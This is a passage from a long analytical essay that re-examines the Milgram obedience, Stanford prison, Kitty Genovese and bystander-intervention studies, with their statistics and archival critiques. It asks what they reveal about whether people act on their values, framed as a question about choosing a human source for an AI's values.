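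- An experiment that supporters cite as an analogue of Milgram's took place entirely online, and its participants harmed nobody and faced no moral dilemma. Evidence from it says little about people who think they are hurting someone.
- Unless people identify with marketing as readily as with science, the high obedience in the marketing-test version is a serious problem for the theory.
- The theory gives no clear forecast for the experiment in which some participants first taught the learner. Teaching might strengthen a participant's attachment to the research, to the learner, or to both.

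Experiments with real shocks haven't supported the theory either. Le and Caspar recruited people from varied cultural backgrounds and split them at the median by how strongly they identified with the experimenter. The two groups refused orders to give shocks about equally often. In an earlier study from Caspar's laboratory, identification did correlate with obedience, but it was no longer a significant predictor once the analysis included other factors. A modest effect could have gone undetected, because a median split discards information and giving mild shocks to a consenting partner takes much less commitment than Milgram's procedure did.

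Someone can believe in a cause and still feel torn about the person it hurts, so the participants' strain is open to interpretation. Grzyb and Dolinski take it, along with the need for so many prods, as proof that participants were not willing followers. Engaged followership can also explain the strain if participants identified with both the cause and the person being hurt, and obeyed when their attachment to the cause was stronger. That makes the theory more plausible and, like the agentic state, harder to refute.

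### Small steps and the difficulty of refusing

The machine made it easy to begin, because the first switch was more of a signal than a punishment. The shocks then increased gradually, so anyone who had pressed the twentieth switch would find it hard to explain why the twenty-first was wrong without admitting that the twentieth had been too. Russell shows that Milgram used this gradual increase on purpose. Milgram wanted his first official experiment to produce high obedience, so he built in what he called binding factors, features that push people into doing what they would rather not do. These included the gradual increase, the payment and the prods.

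The idea that participants went on because the shocks increased in small steps is consistent with their rising strain and with the success of mild prompts. But it can't be the whole explanation, because Milgram used the same switches in the version where the experimenter left the room, and most people in that version stopped early.

Among other changes, participants in that version could stop without telling the experimenter to his face that they would not go on. Nestar Russell and R. Künstler make this central to their explanation, and Milgram had noticed that participants dreaded seeming arrogant or rude. Grzyb and Dolinski cite Künstler's comparison of the conditions. An average of 54.61% of participants completed the experiment where stopping required a direct clash with the experimenter, compared with 11.25% where it did not.

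The gap is large, but an absent experimenter also can't watch, reassure or press anyone. Künstler sorted existing versions rather than running an experiment that made refusing less awkward and changed nothing else. Burger came closer to that by repeatedly reminding participants that they could leave, and most were still willing to go on. Perhaps knowing that they may leave doesn't help people much if leaving still means disappointing the person in the room.

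Fear of a confrontation fits the prods best. In *‘Please continue’*, Kaposi observes that participants quit as soon as they found the experimenter rude, which makes sense if politeness had kept them going. Fear of a confrontation also fits the responsibility shares, because people who go on out of embarrassment know that they are the ones pressing the switch. And it directly predicts the strain. Grzyb and Dolinski support the agentic state, yet they describe participants as torn between not wanting to hurt the learner and not wanting to let the experimenter down.

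### What the recordings show about the memory test

David Kaposi and David Sumeghy asked whether the participants counted as obedient had in fact obeyed. Their study in *Political Psychology*, which Petrova (2026) describes in *Audio tapes reveal mass rule-breaking in Milgram's obedience experiments*, used 136 recordings from four versions of the experiment close to the standard one. For every shock, the participant was supposed to read out a question, judge the answer, announce the voltage, press the switch and read out the correct answer. Participants had practised this sequence, and Robbins, in *Milgram's subjects were never aligned*, adds that the experimenter had told them to follow it exactly.

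None of the obedient participants followed the procedure from start to finish. On average they broke it in 48.4% of their shock sequences, against 30.6% for participants who later refused, counting only the period before they refused. Seven of the disobedient participants made no mistakes until they stopped. The most common violation in obedient sessions was reading the next question while the learner was still crying out. He could hardly have heard it, so another wrong answer and another shock were almost certain to follow. Robbins reports that obedient participants did this in 28.7% of the sequences with protests, and disobedient participants in 9.4%.

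Obedient participants may have committed more violations overall partly because their sessions were longer. Violations became more common as the learner's protests grew and stayed common after he fell silent, and only obedient participants went through all of those later stages. But longer sessions can't explain why they read questions over his cries more often than disobedient participants did, because this difference appeared at every shock that drew a protest.

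These findings count against engaged followership, because people who cared about the memory study would presumably have wanted the learner to hear the questions. They also count against a simple version of the agentic state, in which participants become the experimenter's instruments and so should carry out his instructions. The only step that obedient participants reliably carried out was pressing the switch, which was also the only step the experimenter always insisted on. He rarely corrected them when they skipped or spoiled other steps.

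Kaposi and Sumeghy see this silence as a possible form of coercive control. The experimenter let the shocks lose their scientific justification, yet participants were still required to give more of them. The stated rules no longer applied, and Kaposi and Sumeghy doubt that participants complied freely. The recordings can't settle this, because they capture what people said and did but not why. Kaposi and Sumeghy accept that anxiety, forgetfulness or a deliberate way of coping might explain the violations. Disbelief would also fit, since someone who thought the experiment was a sham had no reason to run the memory test properly. And the participants who refused had the same experimenter, so his silence alone can't explain why some people went on and others didn't.

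### Did they act on their values or against them?

Whether Milgram's participants would be bad sources for an AI's values depends on why they went on, and explanations of that differ sharply. A participant who was certain that nobody was being hurt violated none of his values by continuing, but one who only suspected it gave little weight, at that moment, to the chance that he was wrong.

If the agentic state explains why participants went on, they neither followed their values nor rejected them. A person's conscience might be sound but have no control over what he did while someone else gave the orders. The experiment would then reveal a weakness in how values govern action, but very little about which values the person had.

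According to engaged followership, by contrast, the participant went on because he cared about the progress of knowledge and ranked it above a stranger's pain. His trembling shows that he cared about the stranger too. On this account, the fault lies in his values, or at least in how easily an authority can enlist them.

Gradual commitment and fear of a confrontation both suggest that people acted against their values. Because the voltage rose in small steps, a participant never had to decide whether to give a man 450 volts, only whether to give him 15 more than last time. A participant who feared a confrontation could know that he ought to stop and still fail to say so. Courtesy is also a value, but hardly anyone would say on reflection that avoiding an awkward moment matters more than a man screaming in the next room. If Kaposi and Sumeghy are right about coercion, the participants' conduct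 is even weaker evidence of their values, because they had less freedom to act on what they cared about.

These accounts can each be true of different people, and several can be true of one person at different shock levels, as the interviews suggest. But the evidence that participants acted against their values is stronger than the evidence that they acted on them. Few obedient participants gave the research as a reason when asked why they had gone on, many showed severe strain, and almost nobody went to the highest voltage when free to choose.

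## What remains of the Stanford prison experiment?

Milgram's participants had an experimenter telling them to go on, and most of them stopped early when he left the room. In 1971, Philip Zimbardo, a psychologist at Stanford University, and his graduate assistants Craig Haney and Curtis Banks put ordinary young men in charge of a mock prison. Some of them became cruel although, according to the researchers, nobody had told them to. If that is right, the result is more worrying than Milgram's, because a role is enough to make people do serious wrong without an order.

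### The study as its authors reported it

*Interpersonal Dynamics in a Simulated Prison* (Haney, Banks and Zimbardo, 1973) reports an experiment meant to test the idea that prisons are brutal because of the kind of people who live and work in them. Studying real prisons can't test this, because the people there may already differ from everyone else. So the researchers built a simulated prison and filled it with people chosen for being normal. Seventy-five men answered a newspaper advertisement for a study of "prison life" that paid $15 a day. The researchers kept the 24 who seemed most stable, most mature and least involved in antisocial behaviour, and randomly assigned half to be guards and half to be prisoners. One reserve guard withdrew and two reserve prisoners stayed at home, which left eleven guards and ten prisoners.

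The prison was a stretch of basement corridor with three small cells and an unlit closet for solitary confinement. Local police arrested the prisoners at their homes. On arrival they had to strip and put on a numbered smock with nothing underneath, an ankle chain and a cap made from a nylon stocking. The guards wore khaki uniforms and mirrored sunglasses and carried whistles and wooden batons. Three guards worked each eight-hour shift and then went home, while the prisoners stayed day and night. Zimbardo played the superintendent, and David Jaffe, an undergraduate, played the warden.

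The study was supposed to last up to two weeks. Head counts took ten minutes at first, but some eventually lasted several hours, and guards began to treat meals, sleep and trips to the toilet as privileges. The researchers released five prisoners early, four of them in acute distress and one with a rash that they attributed to stress, and ended the study after six days. In 25 videotaped incidents, guards made 61 of the 67 insults and 27 of the 32 threats. A typical hour was probably milder than these figures suggest, because the researchers taped only about 12 hours and admit they tended to record the dramatic moments.

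Haney, Banks and Zimbardo (1973), in *A Study of Prisoners and Guards in a Simulated Prison*, a shorter version for the US Navy, concluded that the guards' aggression had become a "natural" consequence of wearing the uniform and using the power that came with it. They conceded that demand characteristics had some influence, so they looked at how guards behaved when they thought nobody was watching. Harassment was often worse on the way to the toilet, out of range of the recording equipment. One guard tried to keep a prisoner in solitary confinement all night and hide this from the experimenters, whom the guards considered too soft. Guards who were only performing for the researchers should have eased off when out of sight. The researchers reported only a few such incidents, and they were describing their own study, but any rival explanation has to account for them.

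### How many guards were cruel?

According to Haney and colleagues, "at least a third" of the eleven guards, or about four, became far more aggressive and dehumanising than one would expect in a simulation. Others were tough but kept to the rules, and a few were passive and hardly used their power. So even in the original report, most of the guards may not have become cruel.

Four out of eleven is also a very imprecise estimate, with a 95% confidence interval of about 11% to 69%. That calculation treats the guards as independent, which they weren't. The most hostile guard on each shift took the lead and others copied him, so a few aggressive individuals could have shaped how all the guards behaved. The milder guards never contradicted or interfered with a harsher colleague, so standing by seems to have been more common than cruelty.

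The researchers gave everyone personality tests beforehand and concluded that disposition explained very little. But with only eleven guards, a correlation has to exceed about 0.6 to reach statistical significance, so the study would have missed all but very strong effects of personality. Among the prisoners, there was one strong correlation, of 0.90 by rank, between how long they lasted and their scores on a scale of conventional values and uncritical respect for authority. The true correlation is probably a good deal lower, because there were so few prisoners and several scales to choose from. Even so, the result fits poorly with the study's reputation for showing how little personality matters.

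### What the archive contains

The study's recordings and papers went online in 2018. The French researcher Thibault Le Texier had worked through them for a book whose title translates as "History of a Lie". *Rethinking the Nature of Cruelty* (Haslam, Reicher and Van Bavel, 2019) used his findings and analysed one recording in detail.

According to the original report, the guards received only minimal guidelines, apart from a ban on physical violence. But on the day before the prisoners arrived, Zimbardo told the guards that they could create boredom, fear and a sense that the prisoners' lives were completely controlled by "us, by the system, you, me". These remarks were already public, because Zimbardo had included them in a 1992 film about the study. The archive also contains evidence that Jaffe then held a session of five or six hours with the guards, part of which survives on tape. Jaffe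 told them to give orders rather than requests, and to be inventive about schedules, rewards and punishments. When a guard worried that "some of these sadisms" might cause problems, Jaffe replied that they had access to the Cowell Health Center and could get prisoners there very fast if necessary.

The coaching continued after the study began. One guard wrote afterwards that Jaffe or Zimbardo had specifically told him how to act, such as to be hard on Wednesday after a lenient Tuesday. Another recalled Jaffe telling guards to blow their whistles outside the cells in the middle of the night, and credited him with "very good sado-creative ideas". A third guard had noticed that Zimbardo, who was in charge, wasn't stopping him.

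People who have behaved badly have a motive to blame whoever was in charge, so these recollections need some caution. But one man due to be a guard pulled out after the orientation meeting because he expected too much harassment. He had nothing to excuse, and he had understood the briefing the same way as the others.

The prison rules came largely from Jaffe too. The 1973 report credits them to the guards and the warden together, and Zimbardo later presented them as the guards' own invention. But 11 of the 17 rules were copies of ones Jaffe had drawn up for an earlier mock prison, and most of the others were adaptations. *Should Zimbardo's Stanford Prison Experiment be retracted?* (2025), a Retraction Watch guest post by the sociologist Augustine Brannigan, describes that earlier exercise, which Jaffe and two classmates had run in their dormitory that spring as an assignment for Zimbardo's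 seminar. According to Le Texier, Zimbardo kept quiet about it for 40 years. Many of the punishments at Stanford also resembled those from the dormitory. At least at the start, then, the guards were enforcing rules and using punishments that were largely someone else's.

Some of the distress was faked. Brannigan reports that at least one of the five released prisoners later said he had screamed, cried and threatened suicide to get out, after learning that he couldn't simply leave. His admission doesn't mean all five were pretending, and Le Texier himself accepts that the experiment caused real stress. One of the most aggressive guards, a drama student who put on a Texan accent, also said afterwards that his persona was an act for the camera.

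Play-acting is a weaker excuse for the guards than disbelief is for Milgram's participants. A participant who was sure the shocks were fake could think that nobody was suffering. Haney and colleagues report that most guards later claimed to have been "just playing the role", but that none of them had doubted that the prisoners' distress was real. At least one prisoner's distress was not real, but the guards continued even though they believed they were hurting people.

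The experimenters caused some of the suffering that brought the study to an early end. Textbooks often treat that early end as a measure of the guards' brutality, and the usual account is that the experimenters stopped because they feared for the prisoners' welfare. But Reicher, Haslam and Van Bavel (2018) point out in *Time to change the story* that the archive shows how disturbed the prisoners were when Zimbardo told them they could not leave. Brannigan adds that Stanford's ethics committee seems to have required the experimenters to release anyone who asked.

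### The warden and the reluctant guard

The most revealing item in the archive is an 18-minute recording of Jaffe talking to John Mark, a guard who wasn't being tough. Jaffe tells Mark that the staff have noticed he isn't lending a hand, and that "every Guard is going to be what we call a tough Guard". Mark answers that he isn't too tough, and that if it were up to him he would do nothing and let things cool off. When Jaffe asks him to act like a stereotypical guard, Mark objects that the many police officers he has met behave in all sorts of ways.

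Besides giving orders, Jaffe says that he and his colleagues also think the prison system is rotten and hope the study will lead to reform, perhaps even "revolutionary-type reform". He explains that to show the world what happens when guards behave brutally, they need guards who behave that way, and that the experiment will fail if the guards do. He uses "we", "us" or "our" 57 times, about once every 30 words.

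Haslam and colleagues call this identity leadership. They argue that leaders get people to harm others by persuading them that they and the leader belong to one group, that the group has a noble cause, and that the cause requires the harm. This is the leader's side of engaged followership, a theory Reicher and Haslam also apply to Milgram's participants. The account closely fits Jaffe's words. It also fits one guard's written statement that he thought the experiment was important and that being "guard-like" was part of finding out how people react to oppression.

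But Mark wasn't persuaded and did not become cruel, so the study's best-documented attempt at identity leadership failed to change how he treated the prisoners. Haslam and colleagues accept this, but they think the pressure still had an effect, because Mark remembered knowing that toughness was the norm and feeling badly placed to challenge the other guards. They also acknowledge that the archive can't prove that leadership caused the cruelty, since the sample was small, there was no control group, and these particular guards might have been cruel anyway.

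Haslam and colleagues' theory may not explain all the guards who went furthest. They argue that these guards were trying to work out what the experimenters wanted and then doing it creatively. But a guard who hides a prisoner's punishment from the experimenters because he thinks they are too soft isn't obviously trying to please them. He may enjoy the power, or want to impress the rest of his shift.

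### Zimbardo's defence

Zimbardo replied in 2018 that none of the criticisms changed the study's conclusion. He said the guards had been told to be tough, but not how. He was partly right, because the guards did improvise, and Haslam and colleagues agree that they weren't just following a script. But the guards were also told to blow whistles at night, so they were given at least one instruction about how. And because the experimenters had told the guards to be tough, the study couldn't show that the role alone made them tough.

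The argument became personal. Zimbardo dismissed Haslam and Reicher as "bloggers", according to In-Mind's *Doing ill for ‘the greater good’* (2018), an essay in which critics of the study compared his rhetoric to his warden's. In August 2018 Zimbardo and Haney issued a joint statement with Haslam and Reicher that didn't settle what had made the guards cruel. Tudhope (2018), in *Researchers call for open and respectful debate around Stanford Prison Experiment*, reports that the four welcomed the new information and asked for an open and respectful debate about what it meant.

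Zimbardo and Haney published a formal reply to Le Texier in 2020, which they said responded to several of his major claims, and referred readers to longer responses on the experiment's website. In *The SPE Remains Debunked*, Le Texier (2020) objected that none of Zimbardo's responses mentioned the student exercise on which the study was based. *American Psychologist* rejected his rejoinder because it added little to the discussion and wasn't "sufficiently collegial". Le Texier agreed that it contained nothing new because, he said, there had been nothing new to answer. His complaint about the student exercise is fair, since the exercise bears directly on whether the guards devised the regime themselves.

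Zimbardo's own site now carries a milder claim than the one he made in 1973. *Stanford prison experiment* quotes him as saying that "multiple forces shape human behavior", some internal and some external. Few people would dispute that, but it is a much weaker claim than that the uniform was enough.

### Should the study be retracted?

In March 2025, a few months after Zimbardo's death, Brannigan considered whether the study should be retracted. He thinks retraction would be desirable but is now redundant, and in practice there is nobody to do it, because the journal that published the main paper closed in 1978 and its successors have different names. The study's fame also never depended on that paper. Zimbardo issued a press release at the end of the first full day, newspapers covered the story within weeks, and he was soon testifying to Congress as an expert. Brannigan hopes textbooks will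 report the study more responsibly.

His readers disagreed about retraction. One wanted the original retracted so that students who look it up will know it is unreliable. Another replied that people learn from a retraction only that they shouldn't believe something, while a published critique lets them see why, and gave the example of Gregor Mendel. In the 1930s the statistician Ronald Fisher argued that Mendel's results on inheritance were too good to be true, but later work suggests that Mendel may have been right. If a journal had retracted his papers, it might now have to reinstate them.

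The critics writing in In-Mind also oppose removing the study from the record, although they call Zimbardo's explanation untenable. They argue that some guards did treat prisoners badly and that this still needs explaining. Keeping the study seems better, because the archive casts far more doubt on Zimbardo's explanation of the abuse than on whether it happened.

### What happens when nobody coaches the guards?

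Random assignment shows that the guards behaved differently from the prisoners because of which group they were in. But the guards got the uniform, the baton, the briefing and the warden's encouragement together. To find out what the role does by itself, researchers would have to give people the role without the coaching.

Reicher and Haslam came close to doing this in the BBC prison study, broadcast in 2002. They prohibited violence, as Zimbardo had, but didn't tell the guards how to behave. The guards were reluctant to use their authority. They gradually lost control of the prisoners, and the system collapsed. Oppression like that at Stanford became a real prospect only later, when a participant who promised to restore order won a following among new guards.

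Zimbardo dismissed the study as reality television. His objection has some merit, because people who expect to appear on national television have a good reason not to look like bullies. The study also had only one group, and the researchers who ran it favour the leadership explanation. It shows that the role of guard doesn't always make people cruel, but it is much weaker evidence about what makes them cruel.

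An Australian experiment from 1979 is more useful because it varied the guards' instructions. Haslam and colleagues report that Lovibond, Mithiran and Adams told the guards in each mock prison to run it in an authoritarian, a democratic or a participatory way. Only the authoritarian instructions led to behaviour like that at Stanford. All the guards had the same role, so the role can't explain the difference. But instructions from the people in charge are also part of a guard's circumstances, so neither result shows that circumstances don't matter.

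### Who volunteers for a study of prison life?

The Stanford participants may not have been as ordinary as they looked. Carnahan and McFarland tested this in 2007 by placing two newspaper advertisements that offered students $70 a day, one for a psychological study and the other for a psychological study of prison life. According to a reader's comment under Brannigan's post, people who answered the prison advertisement scored higher on narcissism, social dominance, aggression, Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate others) and authoritarianism.

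Self-selection might explain why the guards were so harsh and took so readily to a hard regime, but it can't explain why they behaved differently from the prisoners, because both groups had answered the same advertisement. Zimbardo's screening makes the self-selection explanation somewhat less likely. Both groups' average scores fell within the middle range for American men on all eight scales of the main personality test, including trustworthiness and empathy. But the test didn't measure narcissism or social dominance, and an average can hide a few extreme individuals, which matters here because about four men did most of the harm.

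### What can still be inferred

The Stanford study is very weak evidence that ordinary people turn cruel as soon as they have power over others. The experimenters coached the guards, who may have been unusual to begin with, and even so, most of the guards may not have been cruel. In Reicher and Haslam's prison study, the guards had no coaching and barely used their power.

The evidence better supports a narrower claim, that when leaders set up a harsh regime and describe it as serving a good cause, some of those under them will do real harm and most of the others will let it happen. A sample of eleven guards is too small to establish how often this occurs, but the recordings show how leaders go about it, which Zimbardo's original account left out.

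For anyone choosing whose mind to use as the source of an AI's values, the content of Jaffe's appeal matters more than the uniforms. Jaffe appealed to Mark's values instead of asking him to give them up. He assumed that Mark disliked prisons and wanted them reformed, and argued that being harsh to the prisoners was the way to achieve reform. He would have had less to appeal to in a person with no interest in reform, so caring about good causes doesn't by itself protect someone from this kind of pressure. Mark heard the whole argument and still refused to be harsh.

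## Do people help less when others are present or when they are in a hurry?

The milder guards at Stanford didn't torment prisoners themselves, but they never stepped in when other guards did. This kind of failure is far more familiar than obeying a scientist's order to shock a stranger, since almost everyone has walked past somebody who might have needed help. Psychologists began studying why bystanders fail to help after a murder in New York.

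### The thirty-eight witnesses

Early on 13 March 1964, Winston Moseley stabbed and sexually assaulted Kitty Genovese near her home in Queens. Two weeks later the *New York Times* reported that 38 "respectable, law-abiding citizens" watched for more than half an hour while he attacked her three times, and that nobody phoned the police until she was dead.

Manning, Levine and Collins (2007), in *The Kitty Genovese Murder and the Social Psychology of Helping*, checked this story against the trial transcripts and other legal records. There were two attacks, not three. Five residents of the flats overlooking the street testified. Three of them had seen Genovese and Moseley together, but none reported seeing the stabbing. One shouted at Moseley and scared him off. Genovese then got up and walked unsteadily round the corner, out of their sight. The second attack took place in a stairwell, where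 only one of the known witnesses could have seen it. Genovese was still alive when the police arrived. Some residents have said neighbours called the police after the first attack, but most of these accounts date from decades later.

Even with the correction, a few people may well have behaved as badly as the newspaper said. Charles Skoller, the assistant district attorney, said the prosecution had kept two witnesses out of court because their "horrible conduct" might distract the jury. He found only about half a dozen usable eyewitnesses, but he believed that many people, possibly more than 38, had heard the screams. There is no evidence that a crowd watched from its windows, but all ten of the popular textbooks that Manning and colleagues examined told the story anyway. Bibb Latané, one of the psychologists whom the case inspired, later called the exact number of witnesses a small-"t" truth,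 according to Macmillan Learning (2014). That is fair for his research, because his experiments don't depend on what happened in Queens.

### A seizure over the intercom

Darley and Latané (1968), in *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, suspected that witnesses might fail to act because others were present, not because they didn't care. They recruited New York University students for what was supposedly a discussion of the problems of college life. Each student sat alone in a small room and talked with the others, whose voices were all recordings, over an intercom that let only one person speak at a time.

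The first speaker mentioned, with some embarrassment, that he was prone to seizures. On his next turn he began to stammer, asked for help, said he was going to die, and choked. His microphone cut out after 125 seconds. The experimenter had said he would not be listening, so a participant who wanted to get help had to leave her room and find someone.

Eleven of the 13 women (85%) who thought they were the only listener left the room before the victim's voice cut out. The figure fell to 62% (16 of 26) when they thought one other person was listening, and to 31% (4 of 13) when they thought four others were. By the end of the researchers' six-minute wait, all the women who thought they were alone had reported the seizure, compared with 62% of those who thought four others had heard it. Everyone who acted did so within the first three minutes.

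Some participants may have seen through the deception, as some of Milgram's did. On a checklist they completed after learning the truth, 20 of 65 ticked "I thought it must be some sort of fake". But the thoughts they ticked did not differ significantly between the groups, so doubt is unlikely to explain why the larger groups responded less.

Three mechanisms could keep a person from helping when others are present. The first is diffusion of responsibility. Each bystander feels less obliged to act because others could, and may assume that someone already has. The second is pluralistic ignorance. Bystanders look to each other for clues about what is happening, and if they all hide their alarm while they work it out, they see calm faces and conclude that nothing is wrong. The third is fear of embarrassment. Someone who rushes to rescue a man who turns out to be asleep will feel more embarrassed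 if other people are watching.

Participants used an intercom and couldn't see how anyone else was reacting, so pluralistic ignorance can't explain the result. Diffusion of responsibility is the obvious candidate explanation, although Darley and Latané thought participants were also afraid of looking foolish. People describe both effects in recent interviews about giving chest compressions to strangers. In *Factors influencing the performance of cardiopulmonary resuscitation by lay rescuers*, one person remembers thinking there was no need to go over because so many people were around. Another says that noise from people nearby would make the panic worse.

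### The bystander's chance of helping and the victim's chance of being helped

A victim doesn't care which bystander helps, as long as somebody does. If each of $n$ bystanders helps with probability $p$, each fails to help with probability $1-p$. If they act independently, all of them fail with probability $(1-p)^n$, so

$$P(\text{someone helps}) = 1-(1-p)^n$$

With the rates from the seizure experiment, counting reports made before the victim's voice cut out, this gives:

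- one bystander: $0.85$
- two bystanders: $1-(0.38)^2 \approx 0.86$
- five bystanders: $1-(0.69)^5 \approx 0.84$

When five people were listening, each was less than half as likely to help as someone listening alone, so the victim's overall chance of getting help was about the same. If all five had been as responsive as a lone listener, he would almost certainly have been helped. Help also came more slowly from the group. Darley and Latané calculate that 45 seconds into the seizure, he had about an even chance of having been helped by a lone listener and no chance with five.

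These groups of two and five are imaginary, because every session had only one real participant. Independence is a reasonable assumption for people shut in separate rooms, but it fails when bystanders can watch each other. If five people copied one another, they would all help or all do nothing, and the victim's chance of getting help would drop from 84% to 31%. Independence can also fail without any contact between bystanders, since a sick man may look drunk to all five of them.

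Stalder (2008), in *Revisiting the issue of safety in numbers*, reanalyzed the data from a 1981 review by Latané and Steve Nida and found that the two kinds of study had different results. The table gives the average chance that at least one person helped.

| Number of bystanders | Separated, aware of each other | Real groups, in sight or hearing of each other |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 61% |
| 2 | 87% | 51% |
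| 3 | 91% | 49% |
| 5 | 93% | 58% |

The columns come from different studies with different emergencies, so the useful comparison is within each column. When bystanders were separated, the victim's chances of getting help rose with the size of the group. When they could see or communicate with each other, Stalder found practically no correlation between group size and the victim's chances. But the figures for separated groups are partly a product of the formula Latané and Nida used to estimate what a full group would have done. Two studies of online requests for help provide better evidence because they used real groups. As more people received a request, each was less likely to respond, but it was more likely that somebody would.

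### How large is the effect, and what does danger change?

People help less when others are present, and this is one of the better-supported findings in social psychology. Barleben and O'Mahony's *Bystander Effect* reports that in 48 of the 56 comparisons in Latané and Nida's review, people helped more often when they were alone. About 75% of people helped when alone, and fewer than 53% did in groups.

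Fischer, Krueger and colleagues (2011), in *The Bystander-Effect*, combined 105 effect sizes from studies of more than 7,700 people and found an average effect of $g = -0.35$, between small and medium. This is equivalent to a correlation of about 0.17. The famous seizure experiment found a much larger effect, with the difference between one and five bystanders equivalent to a correlation of more than 0.5.

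Darley and Latané reported that personality scales, including authoritarianism and acceptance of social responsibility, did not predict who would respond. But with about 65 participants, a correlation had to reach roughly 0.25 to be statistically significant, so they would probably have missed a personality effect as large as the average bystander effect.

Fischer and colleagues found that the bystander effect was weaker when the situation seemed dangerous, when a perpetrator was present, and when helping carried a physical risk. They suggest that people recognise dangerous emergencies faster and more clearly, and that the resulting alarm moves them to act. Other bystanders can also serve as reinforcements. The effect was also weaker when the bystanders were all men, when they knew each other, and when they were ordinary people instead of actors the researchers had told to stay passive.

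In an earlier experiment by Fischer, described in The Psychologist, participants saw a man become violent towards a woman. When the man was small and skinny, 50% of participants who were alone went to help, compared with 6% of those sitting with someone else. When he was large and brutal, the figures were 44% and 40%. The greater danger increased helping only among participants who had company, which suggests that the bigger man left less doubt that the woman needed help, or made a companion more welcome.

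*Bystanders and the Murder of George Floyd* interprets Fischer and colleagues' 2011 meta-analysis as showing that the bystander effect does not hold for violent or dangerous emergencies. Their own summary says, more cautiously, that danger weakens the effect, which disappears or reverses only in certain dangerous emergencies. Experiments also can't settle what people do in real danger, because researchers are not allowed to expose participants to serious harm (Lindegaard, Liebst and colleagues, 2022, *Does Danger Level Affect Bystander Intervention in Real-Life Conflicts?*).

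### Real fights on surveillance cameras

*Would I be Helped?* (Philpot, Liebst and colleagues, 2020) analysed surveillance footage of 219 public disputes in the centres of Amsterdam, Cape Town and Lancaster, ranging from heated arguments to serious violence. Coders counted bystanders as intervening if they made calming gestures, blocked or pulled away an aggressor, or comforted or helped a victim. At least one bystander intervened in 90.9% of the conflicts, and the rate did not differ significantly between the three cities, even though people feel much less safe in Cape Town. The odds that somebody would intervene rose by about 10% with each additional bystander.

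On average, about 16 bystanders were present at each conflict, and just under four of them, or roughly 23%, intervened. If every conflict had had 16 bystanders who each acted independently at that rate, at least one would have intervened about 98% of the time. The real figure is lower, partly because many of the groups were smaller, and perhaps also because some conflicts discouraged everyone present from intervening.

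Earlier estimates from police files and observers in bars ranged from 11% to 74%. Video is a better record than either, but the 91% may still be too high. The coders counted everyone except the two main opponents as a bystander, so some of the people who intervened were probably friends of one of them. The footage also came from business and nightlife districts, where many people may have been drinking. The figure could also be too low, because the videos had no sound and the coders missed anyone who helped only by shouting.

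Philpot and colleagues say they didn't test the bystander effect. They measured whether anyone helped, not whether each person would have been more likely to help if alone. The footage therefore doesn't refute the effect, since someone can help in 91% of incidents even if only 23% of individual bystanders do.

Whether people help also depends on who the other bystanders are and who needs help. In *The responsive bystander*, Levine and Crowther (2008) found that women were more likely to help a female victim as the number of women present grew, while adding men to a group of men had no such effect. Barleben and O'Mahony describe related experiments in which Manchester United supporters saw a jogger fall over. Supporters prompted to think about their team helped him more often if he wore a United shirt than if he wore a Liverpool shirt. Those prompted to think about being football fans in general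 helped both about equally, but still gave much less help to a jogger in a plain shirt. The supporters favoured people they regarded as their own, which looks more like a limit on their concern for others than a misreading of the scene.

### Seminary students in a hurry

Darley and Batson (1973), in *From Jerusalem to Jericho*, based their experiment on the parable of the Good Samaritan, in which a priest and a Levite pass a wounded man and a Samaritan, an outsider, stops to help him. They wondered whether the priest and the Levite had been busier than the Samaritan. An assistant asked each of 40 students at Princeton Theological Seminary to prepare a short talk, either on the parable or on the careers open to seminary students, and sent him to another building to record it. The assistant told some students that they were late, some that the next assistant was ready for them, and some that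 they had a few minutes to spare.

On the way, each student passed a man slumped in a doorway with his eyes closed, who coughed twice and groaned. The researchers counted a student as helping if he stopped or told somebody about the man afterwards. Among the unhurried students, 63% helped, compared with 45% of the middle group and 10% of those who thought they were late.

An error in the random assignment made the middle group far larger than the others. The percentages correspond to 5 of 8 students in no hurry, 10 of 22 in the middle group and 1 of 10 in a great hurry. Because the groups were so small, the true rate of helping could be anywhere from about 25% to 91% for students in no hurry, and from almost zero to about 45% for those in a great hurry. The effect of hurry was statistically significant, but only at the 5% level. The experiment is good evidence that hurry reduces helping,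 but it gives a poor estimate of the size of the effect.

The study is best known for the students who hurried past the man on their way to talk about the Good Samaritan. Of the students who were going to speak about the parable, 53% helped, compared with 29% of the others. The difference was not statistically significant, but a study with 40 people would have had only about one chance in three of detecting a true effect of that size. The study therefore doesn't settle whether moral reflection helps, though readers often conclude that thinking about the parable made no difference. Some philosophers cite the result as evidence that stable good character is rare, and this uncertainty weakens that evidence.

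The students' type of religious commitment didn't predict whether they helped, but it seemed to affect how they helped. Some helpers refused to leave the man alone even after he said he was fine, and insisted on taking him for coffee or telling him about Christ. Among the 16 who helped, this was more common in students with strongly orthodox beliefs ($r = 0.63$). Darley and Batson suggest that the situation influences people's instant decision about whether to stop, and that personality has more influence on what they do next. They proposed this after seeing the data, so it needs a separate test.

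### Bad values, misreading or distraction?

Indifference doesn't explain well why some participants in the seizure experiment did nothing. When the experimenter came in to end the session, they often asked whether the victim was all right. Many had trembling hands and sweating palms, and they seemed more upset than those who had gone for help. Darley and Latané concluded that these participants were still trying to decide whether to act, and had not chosen to stay put.

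Each listener also had some reason to rely on the others. If each of the other four had a 31% chance of reporting the seizure before the victim's voice cut out, the chance that at least one of them would was about 77%. But that leaves nearly one chance in four that a man was choking and nobody had gone for help, and a listener could have removed that risk by opening a door. A person who cared about him and thought it through would have gone. Those who stayed seem to have judged badly under stress, which doesn't require bad values.

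Many of the hurried seminary students may not have understood what they were seeing. Almost all of them later mentioned the man as someone who had possibly needed help, but some said this had not occurred to them as they passed. They had a motive to remember it that way, like the Milgram participants who later reported doubts about the shocks, and that explanation is hard to believe for the few who stepped over him. Others seemed anxious when they arrived, as if they had noticed the man and decided to go on. Darley and Batson point out that these students were hurrying because somebody was waiting for them, so they were torn between two people who needed something. Both motives were decent, although being late to record a talk is a weak reason to leave a sick man in a doorway. Darley and Batson don't report how many students misread the scene and how many chose to walk on.

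Holding back for fear of embarrassment is harder to excuse, since a person can do it while knowing that someone needs help. A similar fear may have kept Milgram's participants from refusing to the experimenter's face. Hardly anyone would, on reflection, defend holding back for this reason, so it too suggests a weakness in how firmly people act on their values more than a fault in the values themselves.

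The participants in the seizure experiment were also poor judges of what had influenced them. Those in the larger groups remembered that other people had been listening but said this had not affected what they did, although the response rates show that it had a large effect. If an interviewer asked someone being considered as the source of an AI's values how she behaves in emergencies, her answer could therefore be sincere and still leave out one of the main things her behaviour depends on.

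## Does behaving well make people behave worse afterwards?

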